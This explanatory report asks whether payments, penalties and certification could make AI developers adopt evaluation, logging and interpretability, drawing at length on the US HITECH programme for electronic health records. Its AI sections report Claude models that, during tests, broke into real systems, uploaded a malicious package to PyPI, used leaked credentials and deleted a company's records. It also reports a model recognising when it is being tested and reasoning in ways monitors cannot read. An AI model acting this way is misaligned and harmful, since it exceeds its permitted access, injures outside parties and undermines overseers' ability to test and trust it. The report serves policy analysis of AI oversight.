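# Can Subsidies and Mandates Make AI Developers Adopt Safety Tooling? Lessons from Electronic Health Records

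## What is safety tooling for AI, and why compare it with electronic health records?

Safety tooling is the software and working practices that a developer uses to find, record and understand dangerous behaviour in its AI systems. It includes evaluation (structured testing), logging (automatic record-keeping) and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). The need is greatest at frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. They already do all three to some extent, largely to their own standards.

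Governments that want AI developers to use more safety tooling could pay them to adopt it, penalise them for not adopting it, or require it by law. The United States has tried something similar in health care. From 2009, it used payments, and later penalties, to get hospitals and doctors to replace paper charts with electronic health records. The records spread quickly, but the effort also led to many problems.

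### Evaluation, logging and interpretability

Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, before or after release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests how much each new one could help somebody build a biological weapon, and publishes the results in a document called a system card. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on one such card, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released that November. Participants had 16 hours and the model's help to complete a research task, either on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or on rare earths, and graders scored their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. But the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, and 13 of the 16 people in the bacteriophage group said they could not have finished in the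 time without it. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have crossed the threshold.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the level of cyber capability it calls Critical, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions as a result.

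Logging is the automatic recording of what an AI system was asked, what it did and who changed it, so that somebody can reconstruct events later. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. Anthropic was able to find the incidents because it had stored transcripts, which record what a model read, wrote and did. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, which the company came across in August, seven months after it happened. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for traces of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found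 the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The same company also had a gap in its logging. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting on the platforms where outside contractors converse with Claude and rate its answers. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the setting switched off both the filters that block help with biological weapons and the recording of what those filters would have flagged. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic had no flags to review, but it still had the raw transcripts, so it could run a model over every contractor message and have staff read the 62 high-risk conversations that were not explained by its own teams' activity or by deliberate attack exercises. Staff found no clearly concerning misuse.

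Interpretability methods use a model's activations, the numbers the network computes between receiving a question and answering it, to work out what the model is representing or computing. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools go through the transcripts of an automated behaviour audit. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on whether the model was internally treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This effect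 also matters for evaluation, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass the test.

Until recently a developer could learn much of this by reading the model's written reasoning, but that method is becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team has turned to present-day safety work. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, which matters for any attempt to legislate.

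### Payments, penalties, duties and certificates

A government can reward developers that adopt a practice with a grant, a tax credit or preference in public contracts. It can also penalize those that don't, for example by paying less for the services it buys from them. A company may still lawfully decline and accept the loss, whereas a mandate makes adoption a legal requirement.

In certification, an approved body tests a product against set criteria and formally confirms that it meets them. Certification doesn't itself move money, but the payment, penalty or duty depends on the result, so whoever writes the criteria decides what counts as adoption. For example, between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's contractor platforms kept raw transcripts but lost the flags that would have prompted someone to read them. A law that pays for "logging" has to specify in advance whether that qualifies.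 Evaluation raises the same difficulty in the form that bothered Mowshowitz, since a certifier cannot pass or fail a model until somebody has set the pass mark.

Attestation is the cheaper substitute. A company signs a statement that it meets the requirement, and the government accepts it without checking first.

Whether to use rewards or mandates is disputed. In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Yonathan Arbel (2026) argues for starting with rewards, partly because mandates currently have little political support in the United States and partly because nobody yet knows enough about making models safe to write good mandates. Arbel argues that rewards would pay for the knowledge that later mandates need, and supports the case with analogies from other industries, including tax credits for rare-disease drugs. Because nobody has tried the scheme on AI developers, the argument rests mostly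 on these analogies.

### Why a company may buy too little safety

The economic case for any of these policies rests on externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside the decision. A company that pays the full cost of a safety practice but shares the benefit with others will invest less in it than everyone together would want.

The Claude incidents show how an AI developer's tests can harm people outside the company. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a real security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic's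 *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Anthropic had to investigate the incidents and was embarrassed by them, but the owners of the attacked systems had no say in how carefully it isolated its tests.

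Safety work also benefits companies that did not pay for it. Arbel points out that a company that publishes a new safety technique pays to develop it, while its competitors use it for free. Anthropic says it disclosed the gap on its contractor platforms partly so that other developers would check for the same fault. If they do, they avoid the expense of discovering it themselves.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the argument runs. Suppose that a logging system costs a developer $10 million a year, and that it prevents harm to outsiders worth $24 million a year. It also brings the developer some benefit of its own, through fewer lawsuits, quicker repairs and calmer customers. Write *b* for that private benefit, *c* for the cost and *e* for the benefit to outsiders. The developer adopts if *b* > *c*. Society gains if *b* + *e* > *c*. Whenever *b* is less than $10 million the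 developer declines, although with *e* at $24 million adoption would always be worthwhile. Now let the government offer a payment *s* of $5 million, so that the developer adopts if *b* + *s* > *c*. Three developers differ only in *b*:

| Developer | Private benefit (*b*) | Adopts with no payment? | Adopts with a $5m payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2m | No | No |
| B | $6m | No | Yes |
| C | $12m | Yes | Yes |

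The government spends $10 million, half of it on C, which would have bought the system anyway. Only B's adoption is additional, meaning it would not have happened without the subsidy. The money is still well spent because B's system produces $30 million of benefit at a cost of $10 million.

A $5 million penalty on companies without the system leads to the same choices. B adopts, and A pays the penalty because adopting would leave it $8 million worse off. But the government now collects $5 million instead of spending $10 million. A mandate can make A adopt too if the fine is large and inspectors are likely to catch offenders. A $60 million fine with a one-in-four chance of detection is an expected loss of $15 million, which is enough to make both A and B adopt. With a one-in-twenty chance, the expected loss is $3 million, and neither company would adopt on financial grounds alone.

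Weak certification can lead even developers who would have adopted real safety tooling to fake it. Suppose a developer can build an imitation for $1 million that satisfies the certifier but prevents nothing. Under the $5 million payment, A now makes $4 million by faking. B would gain $1 million by adopting honestly but $4 million by faking, so it fakes too. C still installs the real thing because its own benefit is large enough. Officials count three adopters, but only one has a working system, the same number as if the government had done nothing.

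We don't know how closely real developers resemble A, B or C, and no one has measured *e* for AI. The private benefit, *b*, can also change. In 1956 Ford offered seat belts for a $9 surcharge and, according to Arbel, gained no competitive edge. Three years later Volvo introduced the three-point belt, let its rivals copy it and built a lasting reputation for safety. When customers reward safety, *b* rises and the case for a subsidy weakens. The externality argument is therefore a reason to look for underspending, but it doesn't establish how much there is.

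### The case of health records, and two tests

An electronic health record, or EHR, is software that replaces the paper chart and holds a patient's history, orders, results and notes. American hospitals and doctors adopted EHRs slowly for decades. In February 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, under which the government paid them to use certified EHRs and later cut payments to those that did not. Use grew about tenfold among hospitals and fivefold among physicians, according to *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* (Barker, Chang and colleagues, 2024). Doctors complained that the software was hard to use, and prosecutors brought fraud cases over both the payments and the certification. Few technology policies have been measured so well. The American Hospital Association has surveyed hospitals about their systems since 2008, and more than half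 respond in an average year. A federal survey covers doctors' offices. Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions, counted 134 million messages in 2008 and 2.5 billion in 2023.

The evidence on electronic health records has faults. Barker and colleagues work for the federal office that is responsible for the certification programme, and their adoption series changes definition in 2014, from counting any record system with certain functions to counting only certified systems. This evidence is still far better than what exists for AI, where the examples above all rely on what developers report about themselves.

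Two tests apply to both health records and AI. The first is whether the subsidy or mandate caused the adoption. A steep rise after 2009 doesn't prove that it did, because some hospitals, like developer C, would have bought records anyway. Barker and colleagues credit federal incentives, but their study is descriptive and they selected hospitals that received the payments. Establishing the cause requires a comparison, for instance with hospitals that could not claim the money.

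The other test is whether adoption achieved its purpose. By 2022 nearly all US hospitals had systems that let patients see their records online, but 57% of people surveyed had been offered online access and used it. A government that counts only installations won't learn whether patients benefit. Counting AI developers that adopt safety tooling has the same limitation. Anthropic audited its models before release and published the findings, which any register of adopters would have counted as evaluation. After reviewing the PyPI incident, the company concluded that this auditing had given no warning of misalignment so severe.

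## Why did electronic health records spread so slowly before 2009?

American hospitals began trying computerized records in the 1960s. The aerospace company Lockheed developed one of the first hospital systems, which El Camino Hospital in Mountain View, California, was running by the early 1970s. The Department of Veterans Affairs and Intermountain Healthcare, a Utah hospital group, started managing clinical data on computers in the same decade. In 1991 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, urged doctors and hospitals to replace paper with computer-based records within ten years, but most did not. In 2004 President George W. Bush set another ten-year goal, an electronic record for most Americans by 2014, and created the office of a national coordinator to pursue it. The blog Health Populi pointed out that the goal came without any funding.

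By 2006, about 12% of doctors and 11% of hospitals had an electronic health record system with all or most of the recommended functions, according to *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology* (Hagen and Richmond, 2008), a review for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses the cost of legislation for Congress. About 24% of doctors had an electronic record of some kind. *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) uses a looser definition and still counts only 48% of independent hospitals as adopters by 2008. It requires just one of two advanced functions (doctors' electronic notes, or electronic ordering of drugs and tests) and counts hospitals from the year they signed a contract.

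### High costs, and savings that went to insurers

An advanced hospital system generally cost more than $10 million, according to the technology chiefs and consultants who spoke to Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues. Published estimates varied widely. Hagen and Richmond cite a consulting firm's model in which electronic ordering for a 500-bed hospital cost $7.9 million to install and $1.35 million a year to run. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, studied 27 hospitals and estimated a cost of nearly $63,000 a bed, or more than $31 million for a 500-bed hospital. Doctors in private offices paid $25,000 to $45,000 each, plus several thousand dollars a year for maintenance, and small practices paid more per doctor than large ones.

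Cost was still the most frequently mentioned barrier after the subsidies began. *Barriers to Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Kruse, Kristof and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 27 articles and found that initial cost made up 18 of 125 mentions of barriers, though the number of mentions is weak evidence of which barrier mattered most.

Hospitals and doctors buy other expensive equipment, so price alone can't explain the delay. A doctor who buys an X-ray machine can bill for every image, but one who buys an electronic record can't bill for the duplicate tests it prevents. Hagen and Richmond cite research in which 9% of laboratory tests looked redundant and doctors cancelled 69% of those when the computer warned them, which implies about 6% fewer tests overall. Most American doctors worked under fee-for-service, in which the insurer pays separately for each service, so the insurer kept the savings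 and doctors who ran tests in their own offices lost income.

The best-known forecast of the benefits, *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* (Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues at RAND, 2005), predicted the same split. It estimated that Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, would receive about $23 billion a year of the potential savings and private insurers $31 billion, while hospitals and doctors would typically lose revenue.

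Organizations that both insured and treated patients had more reason to buy electronic records. Kaiser Permanente, which runs a health plan and its own hospitals, used them to replace some unnecessary office visits with telephone calls and emails, and kept what it saved. Intermountain reported that typing up fewer dictated notes saved up to $12,500 a year for some doctors, while the system cost about $2,500 per doctor. Many small practices could not save this way because their doctors wrote notes by hand.

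Hagen and Richmond explain why insurers didn't pay for the systems, even though they stood to gain so much. A doctor typically treats patients from several competing insurers, so an insurer that paid the doctor extra for using electronic records would also lower the costs of rivals that paid nothing. Patients also changed plans every year, so an insurer that paid for better care now might see the savings go to a competitor later.

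Hospitals also earned little extra money by providing better care. Several hospital studies found that electronic systems could cut medication errors by 50% to more than 90%, although a few others found no drop in harmful drug reactions. But Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues cite evidence that a hospital's quality was only weakly related to how many patients it attracted, and insurers' bonuses for good care were small. A 2005 study found no association between a hospital's profitability and its use of electronic ordering.

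### Disruption, isolated systems and privacy law

Installation slowed doctors down. In a survey that Hagen and Richmond cite, many practices reported that productivity fell by 10% to 15% for at least several months. In a separate study of 14 small practices, doctors lost an average of $7,500 in revenue each. That figure probably understates the disruption, since some of the doctors worked longer hours to protect their income.

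Some problems continued after the training period. In *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum*, Dranove, Forman and colleagues (2012) describe a teaching hospital whose technical staff had designed the records around the severe cases at its main site. During routine visits, doctors at the outlying clinics had to go through many screens in front of the patient. They also spent time cleaning up records because nobody was assigned to update them after an emergency. To fix these problems, the hospital needed to tailor the software to each site and decide who was responsible for what.

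A record system was also worth less when other doctors could not receive its files. A family doctor could save money by sending charts electronically only if the specialist had compatible software, and more than 40 vendors were selling systems. Pete Stark, the congressman who wrote the Medicare payment provisions that HITECH built on, complained that doctors who installed a system often found themselves on an "information island", which he blamed on conflicting technical standards (Stark, 2010, *Congressional Intent for the HITECH Act*). Running the connections brought in little money. The Santa Barbara Care Data Exchange, an early attempt to link local providers in California, failed once its seed funding ran out. Some hospitals and doctors also had a reason not to share records, because sharing made it easier for patients to switch providers.

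Miller and Tucker (2009), in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, found that state laws restricting hospitals' release of health information reduced hospital adoption by more than 24%. Such laws might make patients trust electronic records more, but a hospital that cannot readily share records has less reason to computerize them. Consistent with this, the University of Virginia reported that one hospital's adoption raised the probability that a neighbouring hospital would adopt by 7% in states without such laws, but had no such effect in states with them.

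Nearly half the states, including California, Florida, New York and Texas, had privacy protections affecting hospitals in 2002, according to American Medical News (2009). Privacy laws can account for only a small part of the national delay. Even if every state had had such a law, and each law had cut adoption by about a quarter, repealing them all would have raised the share of hospitals with full systems from 11% to only about 15%. The finding is more useful as evidence that hospitals cared about exchanging records.

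### Market failure or sensible waiting?

Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues give two explanations for the low adoption. One is the externality problem again, a market failure in which so much of the value went to insurers and patients that hospitals would not pay. The other is that many hospitals chose to wait because they doubted the benefits or expected the products to improve. Richard Hillestad, who led the RAND forecast, took the market-failure view. In *The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology*, Hillestad (2008) told a Senate committee that government needed to intervene, possibly with subsidies.

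A subsidy has different effects in the two cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system costs $10 million today and brings a hospital $12 million of benefit over its life. The hospital would gain $2 million by buying now. But if the price will fall to $7 million in two years, and waiting forfeits only $2 million of benefit, the hospital would gain $3 million by waiting. A $1.5 million subsidy would raise the gain from buying now to $3.5 million, so the hospital would buy two years earlier than it otherwise would have. For the hospital and government together, buying early adds $2 million of benefit and $3 million of cost, which is a loss unless insurers and patients gain at least $1 million from the two extra years.

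A hospital might, like developer B in the earlier example, keep only $6 million of benefit from a $10 million system. It would not buy the system even at $7 million, so if a $5 million payment makes it buy, the adoption is additional.

Buyers had good reasons to wait. Prices were falling, and by 2006 some internet-based products cost as little as $2,000 per doctor a year. Dozens of vendors were competing, so a buyer could easily choose a system that soon became obsolete. Hagen and Richmond thought many doctors might wait until their colleagues had tried a system.

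Kaiser, Intermountain and Veterans Affairs adopted electronic records early, which fits the market-failure view better because these organizations kept more of the savings. But they were also large, and large organizations can more easily pay for technical staff. The trend over time doesn't show which view is right either. Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues found that hospital adoption levelled off around 2006, which could mean that every hospital able to profit had already bought a system, or that the remaining hospitals were waiting.

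Both explanations can be true. Hospitals can learn from the mistakes of neighbours that buy early, so each has a reason to let another go first. Waiting is then sensible for each hospital, but adoption is slower than is best for hospitals as a group. This might justify subsidising a limited number of early buyers, even though most of the others would have bought eventually.

### The argument over savings

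The case for a subsidy depends on electronic records being worth having. Hillestad and colleagues estimated that electronic records could eventually save more than $81 billion a year by improving efficiency and safety. They collected published findings about the records' effects, scaled them up to the whole country, and simulated a 15-year period in which adoption reached 90%. By the final year, efficiency accounted for $77 billion of the annual total. The largest savings came from shorter hospital stays, at almost $35 billion, followed by nurses' time, at about $14 billion.

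They called these savings "potential" because they assumed that providers would connect the systems, use them effectively and change how they delivered care. When a published study found no benefit or a negative effect, the team generally attributed this to poor or incomplete implementation. According to Health Imaging, companies with an interest in the technology funded the work, including Hewlett-Packard and Cerner, a maker of record systems. Nextgov's *Rand pegs health IT savings at $81B a year* (2005) reported that companion papers in the same journal issue questioned the findings.

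Hagen and Richmond examined the forecast in detail three years later and concluded that it was no guide to what legislation would achieve. They objected that it left out unfavourable studies and measured savings against 2004 adoption levels, as though nobody would have bought a system without new policy. They also thought that several of the estimated savings were too large. If a test result arrives sooner, the patient may go home earlier but has still had the test, so some of the hospital's costs come sooner instead of disappearing. A small practice that no longer needs anybody to fetch paper charts may still need the same employee to answer the telephone and send bills.

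The Center for Information Technology Leadership made a second forecast, of about $80 billion in savings, which had similar problems. It counted only the savings from exchanging records, and it measured them against a health system without even fax machines.

Hillestad defended the RAND figure as neither a best case nor a worst case, and said that it left out probable savings on billing. He estimated that savings, net of adoption costs, would average about $34 billion a year over the 15 years. The objections about method seem stronger when the question is what a subsidy would achieve. Hillestad and colleagues had assumed changes in medical practice that fee-for-service payment discouraged, and subsidizing software would not remove that obstacle.

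In a 2013 follow-up, RAND analysts concluded that the savings had not appeared because the systems were "neither interconnected nor easy to use", according to Nextgov's *Where are the electronic health record savings?* (2013). Kellermann and Jones (2013), who wrote the follow-up, noted in a presentation that national health spending had grown from $2 trillion in 2005 to $2.8 trillion. That growth doesn't refute the forecast, since nobody knows what spending would have been with paper records, and the 15 years were only half over.

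### Why the same software saved money in some places

Dranove, Forman and colleagues offered a way to reconcile the hopeful and the disappointing studies. They linked a survey of hospital software to hospitals' Medicare cost reports from 1996 to 2009, then compared each hospital's cost per admission before and after it adopted electronic records. On average, costs did not fall, and in many of their analyses costs rose by 1% to 2%. But the change varied widely between places. The researchers separated out the quarter of counties with the highest share of firms in industries that make or rely heavily on information technology (IT). The table shows the change in cost per admission from three years after adoption.

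| Type of record | IT-intensive counties | Other counties |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (such as a shared store of patient data) | 3.4% lower | 1.3% higher, not statistically significant |
| Advanced (electronic ordering or doctors' notes) | 2.2% lower, marginally significant | 3.8% higher |

The average hospital in the data cost $61 million a year to run, so a 3.4% saving is about $2.1 million and a 3.8% increase is about $2.3 million.

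Their explanation is that hospitals have to adapt both software and working routines after installation, and need skilled people to do it. Programmers at other local hospitals seemed especially valuable, while those in other industries made no clear difference once the researchers had accounted for hospital programmers. In-house experience also reduced the initial cost of advanced systems, but hospitals without it caught up within three years. El Camino, the early adopter from the 1970s, was a small community hospital that could draw on Silicon Valley's workers. Hospitals around Milwaukee benefited from being less than 90 minutes' drive from Epic, the country's largest vendor of electronic health records.

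The comparison assumes that hospital costs in IT-intensive counties were not about to fall for some other reason just as hospitals there adopted. It also measures hospitals' costs, which leaves out most of the gains to insurers and patients. Within those limits, it suggests that many of the hospitals that held out were making a sensible choice. A hospital with few skilled workers nearby could expect higher costs even six years after adopting, and a software subsidy would not supply those workers. Market failure remains possible, because a system that raised a hospital's costs might still have saved insurers more than it cost the hospital.

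### What evidence would settle it?

A jump in purchases after a subsidy is consistent with both explanations. Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues ask whether the subsidy changes how many hospitals eventually buy a system or only when they buy it. Without the subsidy, adoption would catch up within a few years if hospitals had been waiting, but would stay lower if the market had failed. Researchers have to estimate adoption without the subsidy from earlier trends and from hospitals that stood to receive less money.

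Comparing hospitals of similar size and local skills that keep different shares of the savings would also help. If market failure slowed adoption, hospitals that keep more of the savings should buy sooner at the same price. If hospitals were choosing to wait, purchases should rise as prices fall and earlier buyers report good results. International comparisons are less informative. In several Western countries more than 80% of doctors had electronic records, usually after heavy government subsidy, but Hagen and Richmond note that American doctors were at least as likely to use sophisticated functions, such as viewing records remotely.

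The results at hospitals that bought electronic records only because of the subsidy help show whether those hospitals were right to hold back earlier. They were right if their costs rise and nobody else benefits, but not if insurers and patients gain more than the hospitals lose. The link that Miller and Tucker found between neighbouring hospitals complicates the measurement. A subsidized hospital may encourage an unsubsidized one nearby to buy, and a researcher who uses the second hospital for comparison will then underestimate the subsidy's effect.

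## How did the US payments, penalties and certification work, and how much adoption did they cause?

The HITECH Act was part of the February 2009 economic stimulus package. Its payments began in 2011, and its cuts to Medicare's rates began in 2015.

A month before HITECH passed, the Congressional Budget Office (2009) estimated the effects of a draft of the law. It expected about 45% of hospitals and 65% of doctors to have qualifying systems in 2019 without the law, and about 70% and 90% with it. On this forecast, nearly two-thirds of the hospitals that adopted by 2019 would have done so without the law. The office also thought almost every provider would adopt within 25 years even without it. Lawmakers therefore had good reason to expect that HITECH would mostly speed up a change that was already coming, and that much of the money would go to hospitals and doctors that would have adopted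 anyway.

### What hospitals and doctors had to do for the money

HITECH paid hospitals for using electronic health records rather than for buying them. To qualify, a hospital first needed a product certified under a programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which President Bush had created in 2004.

Certification changed what vendors sold. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* (Kharrazi, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2018) points out that a product could pass only if it combined functions that hospitals had often bought one at a time, such as laboratory, pharmacy and radiology systems, a shared store of results, and clinical notes. Hospitals could now install several generations of software at once, and many skipped stages.

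The hospital then had to show Meaningful Use, which meant that its staff used the system for a list of required tasks. They had to record diagnoses, allergies, current medications and smoking status electronically, use automated warnings and reminders, and give patients an electronic copy of their information on request. Some tasks had numerical thresholds, such as ordering drugs electronically for more than 30% of the patients who took any. Stage 1 of the requirements, from 2011 to 2014, focused on capturing and sharing data, and Stage 2, from 2014, focused on clinical processes.

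Each stage was all or nothing, so a hospital that missed one objective received no payment for that year, although it could try again the next. Hospitals and doctors attested to their own results, which made false claims possible.

### The Medicare formula

Medicare worked out each hospital's yearly payment by multiplying three numbers:

payment = initial amount × Medicare share × transition factor

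CMS's *EHR Incentive Program for Medicare Hospitals* (2013), a guide from the agency that runs Medicare, defines the initial amount as $2 million plus $200 for each discharge (a completed hospital stay) from the 1,150th to the 23,000th in the year. The Medicare share is the fraction of inpatient days used by Medicare patients, raised a little for hospitals that give charity care. In one of the guide's examples, Medicare patients use 7,000 of 10,000 days and charity care makes up a tenth of the hospital's charges, which raises the share from 70% to 78%. The transition factor is 1 in a hospital's first year and falls to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 over the next three years.

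Take a hospital with 10,000 discharges and a Medicare share of 40%. Dranove and colleagues simplify the initial amount to $1,770,000 + $200 × discharges, which gives the same result to within a few hundred dollars. The first payment is then:

($1,770,000 + $200 × 10,000) × 0.40 = $1,508,000

The next three payments are about $1.13 million, $754,000 and $377,000. The four factors add up to 2.5, so the hospital receives $3.77 million in all. Hospitals that started late received less:

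| First year of payment | Transition factors | Total for this hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, 2012 or 2013 | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | $3.77m |
| 2014 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | $2.26m |
| 2015 | 0.5, 0.25 | $1.13m |

Hospitals could therefore wait until 2013 and still collect the full amount, but each further year of delay cost this hospital more than $1 million.

The official limit on the initial amount, for the largest hospitals, is $6,370,400. Dranove and colleagues print $4,370,200, evidently because they left out the $2 million base. Their own formula gives $6,370,000 at 23,000 discharges. The error probably had little effect on their results, because the average hospital in their data had fewer than 7,000 discharges and the payments they calculated had a correlation of about 0.95 with those Medicare made.

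Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, made similar payments based on a hospital's Medicaid share. Most hospitals qualified only if Medicaid covered at least 10% of their patients. A hospital could collect from both programmes, and the average independent hospital without an advanced system in 2008 could expect $5.3 million in total. An advanced system cost at least $10 million, so that average subsidy covered at most about half of the price.

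*Influence of HITECH subsidy payments on the Rate of Adoption* (Ford, Mennemeyer and colleagues, 2014) reports that doctors in private offices could receive up to $44,000 from Medicare or about $65,000 from Medicaid. These payments were similar to the price of an electronic health record system, but they did not always cover maintenance and the income doctors lost while learning to use it.

Neither formula depended on what the system had cost or when the provider had bought it. A hospital that had used electronic records since 2004 could claim as much as one that bought them in 2010. Like developer C in the earlier example, the first hospital could collect a subsidy for something it would have bought anyway.

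### Penalties, and the final bill

The penalties for hospitals began in October 2014, the start of the government's 2015 budget year. Medicare usually raises its rates every year, and a hospital that did not meet the requirements lost a quarter of the increase in 2015 and up to three-quarters in later years. If the increase were 2%, a hospital that earned $40 million a year from Medicare would lose about $200,000 in the first year and $600,000 in a year with the full penalty. These penalties were small compared with the price of a records system, but they had no end date, whereas the incentive payments stopped after four years.

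Medicaid had no penalties. In the draft that the Congressional Budget Office examined, Medicare's penalties began in 2016. The office expected the penalties to exceed Medicare's remaining incentive payments from 2017 onwards. It estimated the net cost of payments and penalties through 2019 at $30 billion.

Everson, Rubin and Friedman (2020), in *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH*, report that the payments totaled $38 billion, with $21.8 billion going to hospitals and $16.2 billion to doctors and other office-based providers. About 98% of eligible hospitals took part in the program at some point, compared with 60% of eligible office-based providers.

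### Regional centres for small practices

Hospitals near skilled IT workers had saved money with electronic records when others had not, but a Medicare payment did not help a three-doctor practice find those workers. HITECH therefore also paid for regional extension centres to give practical help. ONC funded 60 local organizations to run the centres and set a goal of supporting 100,000 providers, according to the American Institutes for Research's *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (2016). Small primary care practices, rural clinics and practices with many poor or uninsured patients had priority.

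Staff at the centres helped doctors choose a product, deal with the vendor, reorganize office work and claim the payments. They typically contacted doctors at least every two weeks, often in person. Some took doctors through every step, while others gave them materials and left them to do the work themselves. Most centres charged nothing because they thought doctors would not pay, though a few asked for a fee as a sign of commitment. The centres' worst problems were poor software and vendors' business practices, and the evaluators found no reliable way to deal with either.

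The Regional Extension Center programme passed its target. Health Data Management's *As funding ends, Regional Extension Centers adjust business models* reports that the centres helped more than 120,000 providers meet the Stage 1 requirements. The programme received $720 million, which is no more than about $6,000 per provider helped. Doctors who claimed HITECH payments received $31,000 on average.

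It is harder to tell how many of those 120,000 would have managed alone. Among the doctors in the evaluation, 68% of those who worked with a centre received Stage 1 payments, compared with 12% of those who did not, according to Becker's Hospital Review. An earlier government report, cited by Healthcare Dive, found that Medicare doctors who worked with a centre were twice as likely to be paid. But centres often recruited doctors by telling them about the payments, so those who signed up were probably already keener to claim them. The gap between 12% and 68% therefore probably exaggerates what the centres achieved.

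### How far adoption rose

The share of hospitals with a "basic" electronic record, the measure officials quoted most often, rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015. By 2014 nearly all hospitals and about three-quarters of doctors reported using a certified system, according to ONC's *Regional Extension Centers*. In the series Barker and colleagues compiled, adoption rose between 2008 and 2021 by 87 percentage points among hospitals, to about 96%, and by 61 points among office-based doctors, to about 78%. The share of prescribers who could send prescriptions electronically rose from 7% to 92%.

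Hospitals' starting level of adoption depends heavily on how adoption is defined. The 9.4% includes only hospitals with a basic record, which required all ten listed functions to be fully working in at least one clinical unit. A hospital with nine of them working was excluded. Dranove and colleagues used a looser definition, under which a hospital that had signed a contract in 2008 but installed nothing yet was already an adopter.

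Everson and colleagues went back to the 2008 survey behind the 9.4% and to other data from the same year, and found that the answer could be almost anything:

| What counts as adoption in 2008 | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| All ten basic functions working | 9% |
| Hospital reports a fully installed record system | 17% |
| All ten functions, allowing for mistakes in survey answers | 30% |
| Stage 3 or higher on an industry scale from 0 to 7 | 42% |
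| Contract for ordering or doctors' notes (Dranove and colleagues, independent hospitals only) | 48% |
| Hospital reports at least a partly installed system | 73% |

The median hospital already had six of the ten functions, and 28% of hospitals had eight or nine. Those with eight or nine often lacked only electronic drug ordering or doctors' notes, which hospitals tended to install last. Everson and colleagues argue that the 9% figure misled the public and policymakers into thinking nearly all hospitals still used paper. Some news reports added to the confusion by comparing the 9% of hospitals with basic records in 2008 to the 72% with certified records in 2011. Only 28% had basic records in 2011.

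They suggest that with a better measure, Congress might have written a better law, one that offered more to doctors or directed the hospital money to the hospitals that were furthest behind, though they admit this is speculation. But anyone who judges HITECH's effect by comparing the initial 9% with the later 96% for certified systems will overestimate it.

### Hospitals that could not claim the money

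Under HITECH, general hospitals with short-stay patients, including the small rural ones called critical access hospitals, could claim payments from both Medicare and Medicaid. Children's and cancer hospitals could claim only from Medicaid. Psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals could claim nothing, as the American Hospital Association (2016) explains.

Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan and Ashish Jha of Harvard used this to estimate the effect of the payments, in a 2017 study. They followed 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results*. Their measure was the ten-function basic record. Healthcare Innovation's *Health Affairs* (2017), a news report on the study, gives the average yearly gains in adoption before and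 after payments began:

| | 2008–10 | 2011–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |

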